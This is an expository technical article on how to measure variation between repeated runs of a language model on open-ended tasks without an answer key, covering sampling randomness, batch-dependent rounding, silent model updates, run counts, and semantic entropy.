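# Measuring how much a model's behavior varies between runs on open-ended tasks with no answer key

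## What is being measured when there is no answer key

A language model can give two different replies to the same request. This causes little trouble if the request is for a sum or a date, because someone can count how many replies match the right answer. But many requests have no right answer to check against, such as those for advice, a judgment on a dispute, a plan, or a job that the model carries out by operating software. Measuring variation on these tasks means comparing the outputs with one another instead of with a standard. The methods mostly come from research on factual questions, where a standard does exist, and they sometimes suit open-ended tasks poorly.

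A *run* is one complete attempt by a model at a task. All the runs in a set start from the same prompt and settings. If someone rewords the prompt between runs, the rewording may explain any difference, so the measurement no longer isolates variation between runs.

### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*. A separate procedure then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and the model uses the text so far, including that token, to compute the next step. An early draw can therefore affect much of the reply. Suppose the first word of the advice has a 60% probability of being "keep" and a 30% probability of being "stop".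 About 30% of runs will then begin with the opposite recommendation to the most likely one, and the rest of the reply will tend to follow it.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so every run should produce the same output, but in practice runs still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches, the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and rounding makes the totals depend slightly on that order. Users also can't always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature from their requests, and some values return an error.

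Variation between runs can change the substance of a reply. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) condensed 500 US federal appeals, each with a dissenting judge, to five paragraphs apiece. They asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave both verdicts on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Newer models look steadier than these 2024 ones, though on a different task. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), models gave a verdict on two opposing arguments in ten identical trials at temperature zero. Averaged over six datasets, the rate of any change in verdict was 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus, 3.7% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning.

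### A question without an answer key

An *answer key*, also called ground truth, is an independent standard that determines which outputs are correct. An *open-ended* task calls for free text or a course of action and has no single listed correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how often models repeat themselves, describes an open-ended query as one that allows several high-quality responses.

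Suppose a tenant's landlord has not repaired a broken boiler. The tenant asks a model ten times, each in a fresh conversation, whether to withhold the rent. The advice in five replies is to keep paying and complain formally, in three to withhold the rent until the boiler works, and in two to pay for the repair and deduct the cost from the rent.

The ten replies are invented, but real organizations give all three kinds of advice. *Withholding rent for repairs*, from the English housing charity Shelter, warns tenants not to stop paying, because a landlord can evict them for it even while the boiler is broken. In Massachusetts, MassLegalHelp (2025) lists withholding rent over bad conditions among tenants' protected actions. In California, a leaflet from Santa Clara County Superior Court, *Remedies for Obtaining Needed Repairs*, lists lack of hot water among the defects that can justify either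 withholding rent or paying for the repair and deducting the cost from rent. According to the leaflet, the defect must be serious, the tenant must give notice and a reasonable time for repair, and a deduction cannot exceed one month's rent.

The tenant's prompt leaves out where the tenant lives, so it can't have an answer key as written. Adding "I live in Leeds" would count heavily against withholding rent, but would still leave more than one acceptable reply. Shelter's *Tenant deducts from rent or offsets rent arrears because of disrepair* describes a lawful way for tenants in England and Wales to arrange repairs and deduct the cost from rent, after giving repeated notice and getting three estimates. Whether a task has an answer key is therefore partly a matter of degree. Even the 500 appeals have a key of sorts, the party that actually won. GPT-4o matched it 53.9% of the time, slightly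 better than a coin flip. Because the judges had split on every case, it is hard to say how many of the mismatches are errors.

### Amount, importance and quality

People who complain that a model is inconsistent may mean that its outputs differ a lot, that they differ in a way that matters, or that some of them are bad, and each complaint needs its own evidence.

Variation is a property of a set of runs on one task, and totals over many tasks can hide it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a small pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two other models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero. The same model won overall every time, so the final ranking showed no variation, but the verdicts differed between runs on 10 of the 50 prompts.

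Whether a difference matters depends on what the output is for. The practitioners interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) wanted consistency in factual tasks and diversity in tasks such as creative writing. In law, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) faults an earlier study for reporting how widely a model's answers spread but not how often the final verdict flips, which is the figure with legal consequences. Too little variation can also be a defect. *Artificial Hivemind* found that models repeated themselves on 100 open-ended queries even under settings chosen to force variety. For the tenant, whether the rent gets paid matters far more than whether a reply mentions the council or the ombudsman first. Any measurement therefore needs an *equivalence criterion*, a stated rule for what counts as the same output, which somebody has to choose to suit the use.

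Variation between runs is a poor guide to quality. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of replies in which one model had reached opposite verdicts on the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them; the replies weighed the arguments differently. Claude 3.5, by contrast, gave the same verdict in all 20 runs on 89% of the questions but agreed with the courts only 52.9% of the time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) provides clearer evidence that consistent answers can be wrong, because its questions about contracts had an answer key. One model gave the same label in all three repetitions on 24 of 30 items, and the label was wrong on three of those. Another did so on 25 items and was wrong on four.

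Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, accordingly treat consistency as a property of a model and a prompt that is separate from accuracy but may help to predict it. Much of the literature understandably blurs the two. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, define uncertainty as the spread of what the model might output and point out that it has no ground truth of its own. Researchers therefore test an uncertainty score against something that does, most often the correctness of the answers. Passing this test shows that a score can flag wrong answers to questions with an answer key, but nobody can run the test on the tenant's question, which has no key.

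### From ten replies to one number

The crudest way to compare the tenant's ten replies is to check whether the texts are identical. They will not be, because one reply opens with sympathy about the cold, another goes straight to the law, and two that agree on everything phrase it differently. Exact matching would count ten different answers. It would very likely have counted ten even if every reply had advised the tenant to keep paying, so the count carries no information about the advice. Liang and colleagues give a smaller example, in which "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer but share only their digits.

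Most methods replace exact matching with a shared three-step template, which Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) write as U = F(S) in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*.

1. Collect N runs of the same task.
2. Fill an N-by-N table S, in which the entry in row i and column j records how alike runs i and j are. Whatever supplies these entries is the *comparison function*.
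3. Reduce the table to a single number U, the *summary score*, by some rule F.

With ten runs the table has 100 cells. Ten of them compare a run with itself, and the other 90 contain each pair twice, which leaves 45 distinct pairs. The simplest summary score is the *disagreement rate*, the share of pairs that the comparison function counts as not equivalent. If the criterion is "the same recommendation", the five replies in favor of paying and complaining make 10 agreeing pairs, the three in favor of withholding make 3, and the two in favor of repair-and-deduct make 1. That is 14 agreeing pairs and 31 disagreeing ones. Other criteria applied to the same ten replies give other numbers:

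| Equivalence criterion | Sizes of the groups | Disagreeing pairs | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | ten groups of 1 | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| Same recommendation | 5, 3, 2 | 31 of 45 | 69% |
| Same answer to "should I go on paying the full rent?" | 5, 5 | 25 of 45 | 56% |

None of these figures is the true one. A disagreement rate quoted without its criterion means very little.

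Other summary scores average a graded similarity over all the pairs, or compute an entropy over groups of replies with the same meaning (semantic entropy). Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on the summary score and neglected the comparison function, which they usually borrow from software built for other purposes. When Hoche's team substituted their own comparison function and kept the summary scores unchanged, the scores flagged wrong answers better in 120 of 126 test settings.

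That is strong evidence for factual questions, but it may not carry over to the tenant example. Hoche and colleagues trained their comparison function on the assumption that all correct replies to a question mean the same thing. The assumption fails on an open-ended task, where "pay the rent and complain" and "make the repair and deduct the cost" can both be sound advice but mean different things.

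Apart from human readers, researchers mostly use three kinds of comparison function. An *entailment model*, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Researchers usually count two replies as equivalent if the model classifies each as following from the other.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a program called a text encoder computes from a text. The encoder is designed so that texts with related content get lists that are close together, as measured by the distance or angle between them. Texts with related content can still disagree, as "withhold the rent" and "do not withhold the rent" do.

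A *judge* is a language model that a researcher asks to compare, classify or score outputs. It can apply a criterion written in ordinary words, such as whether two replies recommend the same course of action. Its verdicts may also change from run to run, as the 50-prompt pilot showed.

The template also extends to *agents*, which are models that act through tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. For agents, the comparison is between *trajectories*, the ordered records of the actions taken in each run. Suppose the tenant hands the problem to an agent with access to email and online banking. In one run it looks up the local law, writes to the landlord and stops. In another it writes first and looks up the law afterwards, and in a third it cancels the rent payment. The first two trajectories differ in order but may leave the tenant in much the same position. The third differs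 by a single action, but the tenant could lose the home as a result. A comparison function for trajectories needs a rule for which differences count.

### Failures that rerunning can catch

An *erratic failure* appears in only some runs, or takes a different form each time. A *systematic failure* recurs in the same form in most runs. (Statisticians make a related distinction between variance and bias.) Suppose the tenant lives in England, where withholding rent is the dangerous advice. If three replies in ten are bad, a tenant who gets a bad one and asks twice more has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one reply that contradicts it, assuming the runs are independent. The contradiction doesn't show which reply is right, but it gives the tenant a reason to check before withholding rent. Now suppose all ten replies had recommended withholding. The disagreement rate under the "same recommendation"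 criterion would be zero, the same as for ten good replies. Asking an eleventh time would very probably produce the same advice, and the tenant would learn of the danger only from another source, such as Shelter's page or an eviction notice from the landlord.

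## Producing the runs: sources of randomness and how many runs to take

A disagreement rate describes the model only if nothing else changed between the runs. Even with the same prompt and settings, outputs can differ because of the random draw of tokens, rounding in the server's arithmetic, an unannounced change to the model, or a change in an agent's tools or data. A researcher can hold some of these fixed but can only record others.

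### Random draws of tokens

The serving software computes the probability of each token i from a raw score, z_i, that the model gives it:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an invented example in which a customer-service agent chooses among four next steps:

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
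|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, the three most likely steps add up to 98%, so the agent will never deny the request, which it would do about once in fifty runs with top-p switched off. A study that uses a low top-p can therefore miss behavior that users see under other settings.

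The draw relies on a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed and the same probabilities give the same tokens, so ten runs with one seed would come out alike. It makes more sense to give each run its own seed and record it, so that somebody else can replay the run. SGLang, a free program for serving models, accepts a separate seed with each request, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

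The temperature should normally match the one used in the setting being studied. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set it to zero so that any variation would come from other sources. They acknowledge that this may overstate reliability where a higher temperature gives the best accuracy. The reasoning models they tested had no temperature setting, so they ran those models with the providers' defaults.

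### Rounding at temperature zero

Runs at temperature zero still differ, mostly because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Rounding doesn't cause variation if the order stays the same. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results each time. On a shared server, however, the order changes with the batch size:

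1. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals.
2. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the token scores.
3. If two tokens are almost tied for the top score, that small change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token.

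In the main experiment, the company gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with another model. Replies often matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, the rest diverged almost immediately.

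Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. All 1,000 replies then came out identical, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 55 with the new code, or 42 after some tuning. LMSYS built the method into SGLang later in 2025 and reported an average slowdown of 34%. The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. Gond's team found that a single request needing identical output cut the speed of a batch of 11 by 56%. Faster methods have followed. *CoRun* (2026), for example, pads the calculations to control their sizes and produces text 15 to 324% faster than batch-invariant software.

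These modes don't yet work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four deterministic configurations of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. With Google's Gemma3-4B, the scores from all four changed when the server batched, split or cached the prompt differently. The test required every digit of the scores to match, which is stricter than requiring the same text. Qin's team also built a server that passed all of their tests.

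Rounding also matters above temperature zero, because it slightly shifts the probabilities from which the software draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. Reusing a recorded seed may therefore not reproduce a run. People who use a model through a company's service usually can't control the batching. The resulting rounding noise does little harm to most studies of variation, since users of the service get the same noise. Removing it is worth the effort when a researcher needs to replay runs exactly or to show that a difference has some other cause.

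### Unannounced model updates

A provider may change the model partway through a study. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a name that always refers to the same version. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify which version was answering.

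A model update partway through a set of runs can make the model look erratic. Suppose the model advises the tenant to keep paying rent in all five runs before the update, and to withhold it in all five runs after. The disagreement rate is 25 of 45 pairs, or 56%, even though each version gave the same advice every time.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to detect such changes. They send the model the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities reported for the most likely tokens. Rounding makes the probabilities fluctuate, so they compare averages over repeated requests. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. The team monitored 189 model services for more than four months. On the 14 run by Fireworks, they flagged nine likely changes, or about two per service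 per year. The method works only on services that report token probabilities, and only 23% of the services the team could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers an alternative that uses only the output text.

Researchers can take precautions against model updates by requesting a dated version, logging the time of every run, and finishing all the runs of one task close together. A study that compares two prompts should alternate between them, so that an update affects both. Running a downloaded copy of the model locally avoids these updates.

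### Tools and surroundings that change

Two runs of an agent repeat the same task only if they start from the same situation as well as the same prompt. If the tenant's agent emails the landlord in its first run and that email is still in the sent folder when the second run begins, the second run starts from a different situation. Web pages, databases and the time of day can also change between runs, and setting a seed has no effect on them.

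Hydari and Iqbal recommend saved copies of the environment, simulated tools or recorded tool outputs. If the agent tries a new search, there is no recorded output to return. A simulated mailbox and bank account that reset before each run avoid this problem but are somewhat less realistic. If the study needs live tools, the researcher can store everything they return. A reader can then check whether two runs diverged before or after they received different information.

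Runs that crash or time out should be recorded too, because leaving them out would hide variation in whether the agent finishes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of agent configuration and task finished in some runs but not in others.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Running ten rewordings of a prompt once each doesn't separate the effect of wording from chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, makes the same point about test scores, where a model's particular trouble with one question can't be distinguished from noise without repeated trials. To attribute a difference to wording, a study therefore needs an identical-prompt control, meaning repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

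In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probability of future events, and wrote three paraphrases of each of 104 questions. GPT-4's forecasts for the same event differed by more than 20 percentage points on 12.5% of the questions. As a control, they also asked the exact same question four times. Chance accounted for less than a fifth of the large differences, so most of them came from wording, at least for those older models. A control like this should have as many runs as there are wordings, because the gap between the highest and lowest forecast tends to grow with the number of forecasts.

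In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) tested which parts of a prompt affected a model's answer. They ran each prompt ten times, deleted one part, and ran the shortened version ten times. They kept only prompts on which at least 70% of the original runs gave the same answer. This filter makes the effect of a deletion easier to see, but it excludes the prompts on which the model varies most.

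A researcher can run each wording of the prompt several times, then compare how often two runs disagree when they share a wording with how often they disagree when they don't. If these rates are 40% and 45%, wording adds little variation. If a judge makes the comparisons, its own noise affects both rates.

### How many runs

Most studies take between 5 and 30 runs per task. Rabanser and colleagues took five, Levy and colleagues ten, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, in their study of legal appeals, 20. The number needed depends mainly on how rare a behavior the study has to detect. If a behavior has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)^n. For a behavior with a 5% chance per run, the chance that it never appears in ten runs is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

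| Runs | Chance of missing a 20% behavior | Chance of missing a 5% behavior | Chance of missing a 1% behavior | Highest rate still plausible if the behavior never appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% | 26% |
| 15 | 4% | 46% | 86% | 18% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% | 14% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 21% | 74% | 10% |

The last column gives how often a behavior must occur for the chance of missing it to fall to 5%. If ten runs contain no dangerous advice, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model gives such advice at most about 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once, we need 59 runs if it occurs in 5% of runs and 299 if it occurs in 1%. Ten runs of the Feynman prompt would have missed "New York City" about 92% of the time.

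Estimating an average over many tasks takes far fewer runs of each task. Two runs per task give a disagreement rate that is correct on average, but an entropy computed from so few runs tends to be too low. With 500 tasks and two runs of each, a researcher can estimate the overall rate quite well but learns almost nothing about any one task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* similarly reports that five runs were enough, on average, to tell agent configurations apart, but the interval around any single configuration's score on a task stayed wide.

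One run per task is risky even for estimating an average score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 agent runs on a set of software-repair tasks with an answer key. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, which is as large as many reported improvements. The paper recommends choosing the number of runs beforehand with a power analysis, which calculates how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

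### Why intervals should resample tasks

In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), each model attempted 15 tasks five times under each condition, giving 75 attempts per condition. Attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. In the extreme case, where all five attempts at a task always have the same result, the 75 attempts contain only 15 independent results. A confidence interval computed as if all 75 were independent would be too narrow by a factor of √5, about 2.2. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that ignoring such clusters can make a score seem much more precise than it is.

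The data-engineering study avoids this with a cluster bootstrap. It draws 15 tasks at random from its set of 15, allowing repeats, takes all five attempts at each task drawn, and computes the score. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the spread of the scores to get the interval. These intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals computed from individual attempts.

Resampling individual runs also biases the disagreement rate downward, because a resample often contains the same run twice and the two copies always agree. With ten runs, the rate falls by a tenth on average, so the tenant's 69% would become 62%. Resampling whole tasks avoids this by keeping each set of runs intact, but it works poorly with few tasks, and the data-engineering study reports its own intervals as approximate.

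### What a study must report

Other researchers can repeat a measurement only if the study gives:

- the full text that the model received, including standing instructions, retrieved documents and descriptions of tools;
- the provider, the dated model version and the time of each run or, for a model run locally, the hardware, the serving software and any deterministic mode;
- the temperature, top-p, seeds, length limit and reasoning setting, with a note of any that the provider did not disclose or allow users to change;
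- for agents, the software around the model, the starting state of the environment and the way it was reset;
- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and the reason for every failed or excluded run;
- the method behind the uncertainty intervals.

The raw outputs are also worth publishing, because other people can then apply a different equivalence criterion without rerunning the model, which may be impossible once the provider has withdrawn it.

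## Grouping outputs by meaning and computing entropy

One way to measure variation is to group runs whose outputs mean the same thing, then calculate entropy, which measures how spread out the runs are across the groups. Entropy is zero when every run falls into one group and highest when every run has its own group. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the best-known version of this method, *semantic entropy*, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023).

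"Semantic Uncertainty" illustrates why outputs need to be grouped, using the example of a model asked to name the capital of France. Suppose it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different outputs, but 0.33 if the first two, which differ only in wording, are merged.

### Sorting the runs

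The software sorts the runs with an entailment model, taking them one at a time:

1. It puts the first run in a group of its own.
2. It compares the next run with the first member of each existing group, and checks whether each text follows from the other.
3. If both directions hold, it adds the run to that group.
4. If no group matches, it opens a new one.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every run has a group.

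The software puts the question in front of both texts before comparing them. The bare word "Paris" doesn't entail anything, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence. Ten runs need at most 45 comparisons, or 90 calls to the entailment model, since each comparison has two directions. If every run matches the first, nine comparisons are enough. Kuhn's team found that this takes much less compute than generating the answers.

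The two-way test is strict enough to separate two replies when one only adds to the other. "Keep paying the rent and write to your landlord" entails "keep paying the rent", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two replies go into separate groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this went wrong, in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some runs gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The software put these answers in separate groups and scored the model as uncertain, although the exact day probably didn't matter.

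Two-way entailment therefore treats two texts as equivalent only if they have the same content. The tenant in the boiler example needs a looser criterion, that two replies make the same recommendation. A researcher could get closer to this by summarizing each reply's recommendation in one sentence and grouping those sentences, though the summarizing may introduce mistakes.

### From group sizes to entropy

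If n_i of the N runs fall into group i, the entropy of the group shares is

H = −Σ_i (n_i / N) ln(n_i / N)

The tenant's ten replies fall into groups of five, three and two, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

H = 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.03

The entropy is in nats because it was computed with natural logarithms. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of groups, which is easier to picture. Here e^1.03 is 2.8, so the replies are about as varied as if the model had chosen evenly among 2.8 recommendations.

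| Sizes of the groups (ten runs) | Entropy in nats | Effective number of groups | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 56% |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 2.6 | 53% |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 69% |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 100% |

Entropy and the disagreement rate can rank two sets of runs differently. A model whose answers split 5–5 contradicts itself slightly more often than one whose answers split 7–1–1–1, but the second has higher entropy because it gives four different answers. Entropy is more sensitive to rare answers. The disagreement rate is better for estimating how likely two users are to get conflicting advice.

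### Weighting runs by their probability

The formula above counts every run equally. The main version of semantic entropy in Farquhar's paper instead weights each run by the probability p(s) that the model gave to its text s:

P_i = Σ_{s in group i} p(s) / Σ_{all runs} p(s)

H = −Σ_i P_i ln P_i

Suppose three runs on the rent question produce "Yes" with probability 0.45, "Yes, keep paying" with probability 0.15 and "No" with probability 0.20. The first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one group with a total probability of 0.60. Dividing each group's probability by the overall total of 0.80 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and an entropy of 0.56. Counting the runs in each group instead would give weights of two-thirds and one-third, and an entropy of 0.64.

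Weighting replies by their probability favors short ones, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities and shrinks quickly with length. If two replies both average 0.9 per token (as a geometric mean) but one has 100 tokens and the other 200, the shorter is about 38,000 times as probable and would get nearly all the weight. The usual remedy, length normalization, replaces the product with the geometric mean, which would be 0.9 for both. Farquhar's team reports some practical success with it but little theoretical justification. After normalization, long replies from one model will often have similar weights, so the weighted entropy should be close to the count-based one.

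Only the count-based version works when a provider hides token probabilities. Farquhar's team used it for GPT-4, which didn't expose token probabilities at the time, and Chauvin's team found that many services still don't. Counting seems to work almost as well, because the two versions flagged wrong answers about equally well in Farquhar's experiments.

The 2023 paper had used another formula, which averages the logarithms over the K groups found:

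−(1/K) Σ_i ln P_i

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, object that the 2023 formula is correct only if the groups in the sum are random draws from the model's distribution over meanings. But each group appears in the sum once, however many runs fell into it, so a rare group counts as much as a common one. With three groups weighted 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39, but the formula gives 2.03, which is above the maximum for three groups, ln 3 or 1.10.

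Aichberger's team compared the two formulas on four OPT models, an early open family from Meta, and three sets of questions. Weighting each logarithm by the group's probability flagged wrong answers better in all 12 combinations of model and question set. The gain was small on two of the sets but very large on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. With the biggest model on that set, the chance that the score ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one (the AUROC) rose from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.86. Published semantic entropy figures may therefore not be comparable, and a study should state which formula it used.

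### Why few runs give too low a figure

Count-based entropy tends to be too low because a small sample often misses rare groups. Suppose a model advises paying the rent 90% of the time and withholding it 10% of the time. The true entropy is 0.33. About 35% of ten-run samples contain no advice to withhold, so their estimated entropy is zero. Some samples give estimates above 0.33, but the average is about 0.27.

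By a standard approximation, the average shortfall is (K − 1)/(2N), where K is the number of groups the model can produce and N is the number of runs. With two groups and ten runs, it is 0.05. If the tenant's model can produce only three recommendations, the shortfall over ten runs is 2/20, or 0.10, and adding it back raises the entropy estimate from 1.03 to 1.13. With thirty runs, the shortfall would be about 0.03.

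The approximation depends on K, which is unknown because the model may be able to give answers that haven't appeared yet. It also needs N to be well above K. For example, a model with 50 equally likely answers has a true entropy of 3.91 nats, but ten runs can't give an estimate above 2.30 nats.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) borrows a solution from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in an area from a limited sample. The semantic alphabet size is the number of different meanings a model could give in reply to a prompt. If N runs fall into k groups, and f of those groups contain only one run, then f/N estimates the chance that the next run will start a new group. The estimated alphabet size is kN/(N − f).

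Suppose ten runs fall into groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The estimate is 5 × 10/7, or about 7.1, so roughly two meanings have yet to appear. The corrected entropy uses this in two ways. It shrinks each observed share to make room for the unseen groups, and it divides each term by the chance that a group of that size would show up in the sample at all:

H = −Σ_i q_i ln q_i / (1 − (1 − q_i)^N)

where q_i is the observed share n_i/N multiplied by k and divided by the estimated alphabet size. In this example the entropy rises from 1.42 to 1.81. For the tenant it rises only from 1.03 to 1.08, because no recommendation appeared just once.

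The estimate breaks down when every run has its own group, since N − f is then zero. McCabe's team therefore calculates a second estimate of the alphabet size from the entailment model's graded scores. They use it when the first is undefined, and otherwise take the larger of the two. (The worked figures above assume that the second is no larger.)

To test the correction, they used the probability-weighted entropy of 100 runs as an estimate of the true entropy. With ten runs, the corrected figure was closer to this estimate than the plain count was in all 20 combinations of five models and four sets of questions. The correction reduced the mean squared error by about a third on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and by more than half on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The 100-run estimate is probably still a little low, because they found that the weighted version also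 underestimates entropy.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the unseen share, m, in another way. Given a value for m and a rough number of unseen groups, one can calculate what share of the model's answers a sample of N runs should miss on average. *SENECA* searches for the value of m at which this calculation returns m itself, then shrinks the observed shares by that amount and applies the corrected formula.

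In simulations with ten samples, SENECA helped most when there were more possible groups than samples. In those cases, the plain count's typical error ranged from 0.81 to 1.39, depending on how the probabilities were distributed, while SENECA's ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. With ten or fewer possible groups, the plain count's error was between 0.33 and 0.37, and SENECA reduced it to between 0.25 and 0.33.

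SENECA doesn't improve on the plain count when all ten runs fall into one group, because both give an entropy of zero. Ten matching runs are still compatible with a second answer that appears up to 26% of the time, which would mean an entropy of up to 0.57. Reporting "no variation in ten runs" is therefore safer than reporting zero entropy.

### Where the grouping breaks

Sorting runs into groups assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but an entailment model's judgments may not be. Kuhn's team acknowledges that the classifier makes errors and sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. When its judgments are not transitive, the groups can depend on the order in which the software processes the runs.

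Suppose three runs give this advice:

- A: keep paying the rent.
- B: keep paying the rent and write to your landlord.
- C: keep paying the rent, write to your landlord and tell the council.

Suppose also that the entailment model is lenient enough to match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the software starts with A, B joins A's group. C is compared with A, the group's first member, and doesn't match, so it starts a second group and the entropy is 0.64. If the software starts with B, both A and C join its group and the entropy is zero. The entropy differs only because of the order, since the runs and the entailment model's judgments are the same in both cases.

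Kuhn's team noticed no problem in practice, but their answers were mostly a few words long, and longer advice creates far more chances for near matches. A quick check is to shuffle and regroup the runs several times, then report how much the entropy changes.

A more basic problem with long replies is that two of them can agree on some claims and differ on others. Two replies to the tenant might both advise paying and complaining, but one gives the landlord 14 days to respond and the other gives 28, so they don't match under a strict two-way test. If each of the ten replies has a unique detail, the software makes ten groups and the entropy is 2.30, the maximum, even if all ten recommend the same thing. The measure then can't distinguish a model that changes its recommendation from one that changes only the details.

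Splitting groups too finely also interferes with the small-sample corrections. McCabe's team points out that such splitting raises the entropy estimate while having few runs lowers it, so the overall error could go either way. Their correction may increase the error, because it treats groups of one as a sign of unseen meanings. If those groups are really paraphrases that the classifier failed to match, the correction raises an estimate that was already too high. It makes sense to read the groups before correcting the entropy.

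### Checking long text one claim at a time

Farquhar's team developed a variant for longer text and tried it on short biographies written by GPT-4. Regenerating each sentence and comparing the versions didn't work well, because one version might cover the person's family and the next their profession. They fixed the topic by turning each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
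2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, with the preceding part of the biography in its prompt.
4. The software groups the three new answers together with the original claim and computes the count-based entropy of the four.
5. It averages the six entropies to get a score for the claim.

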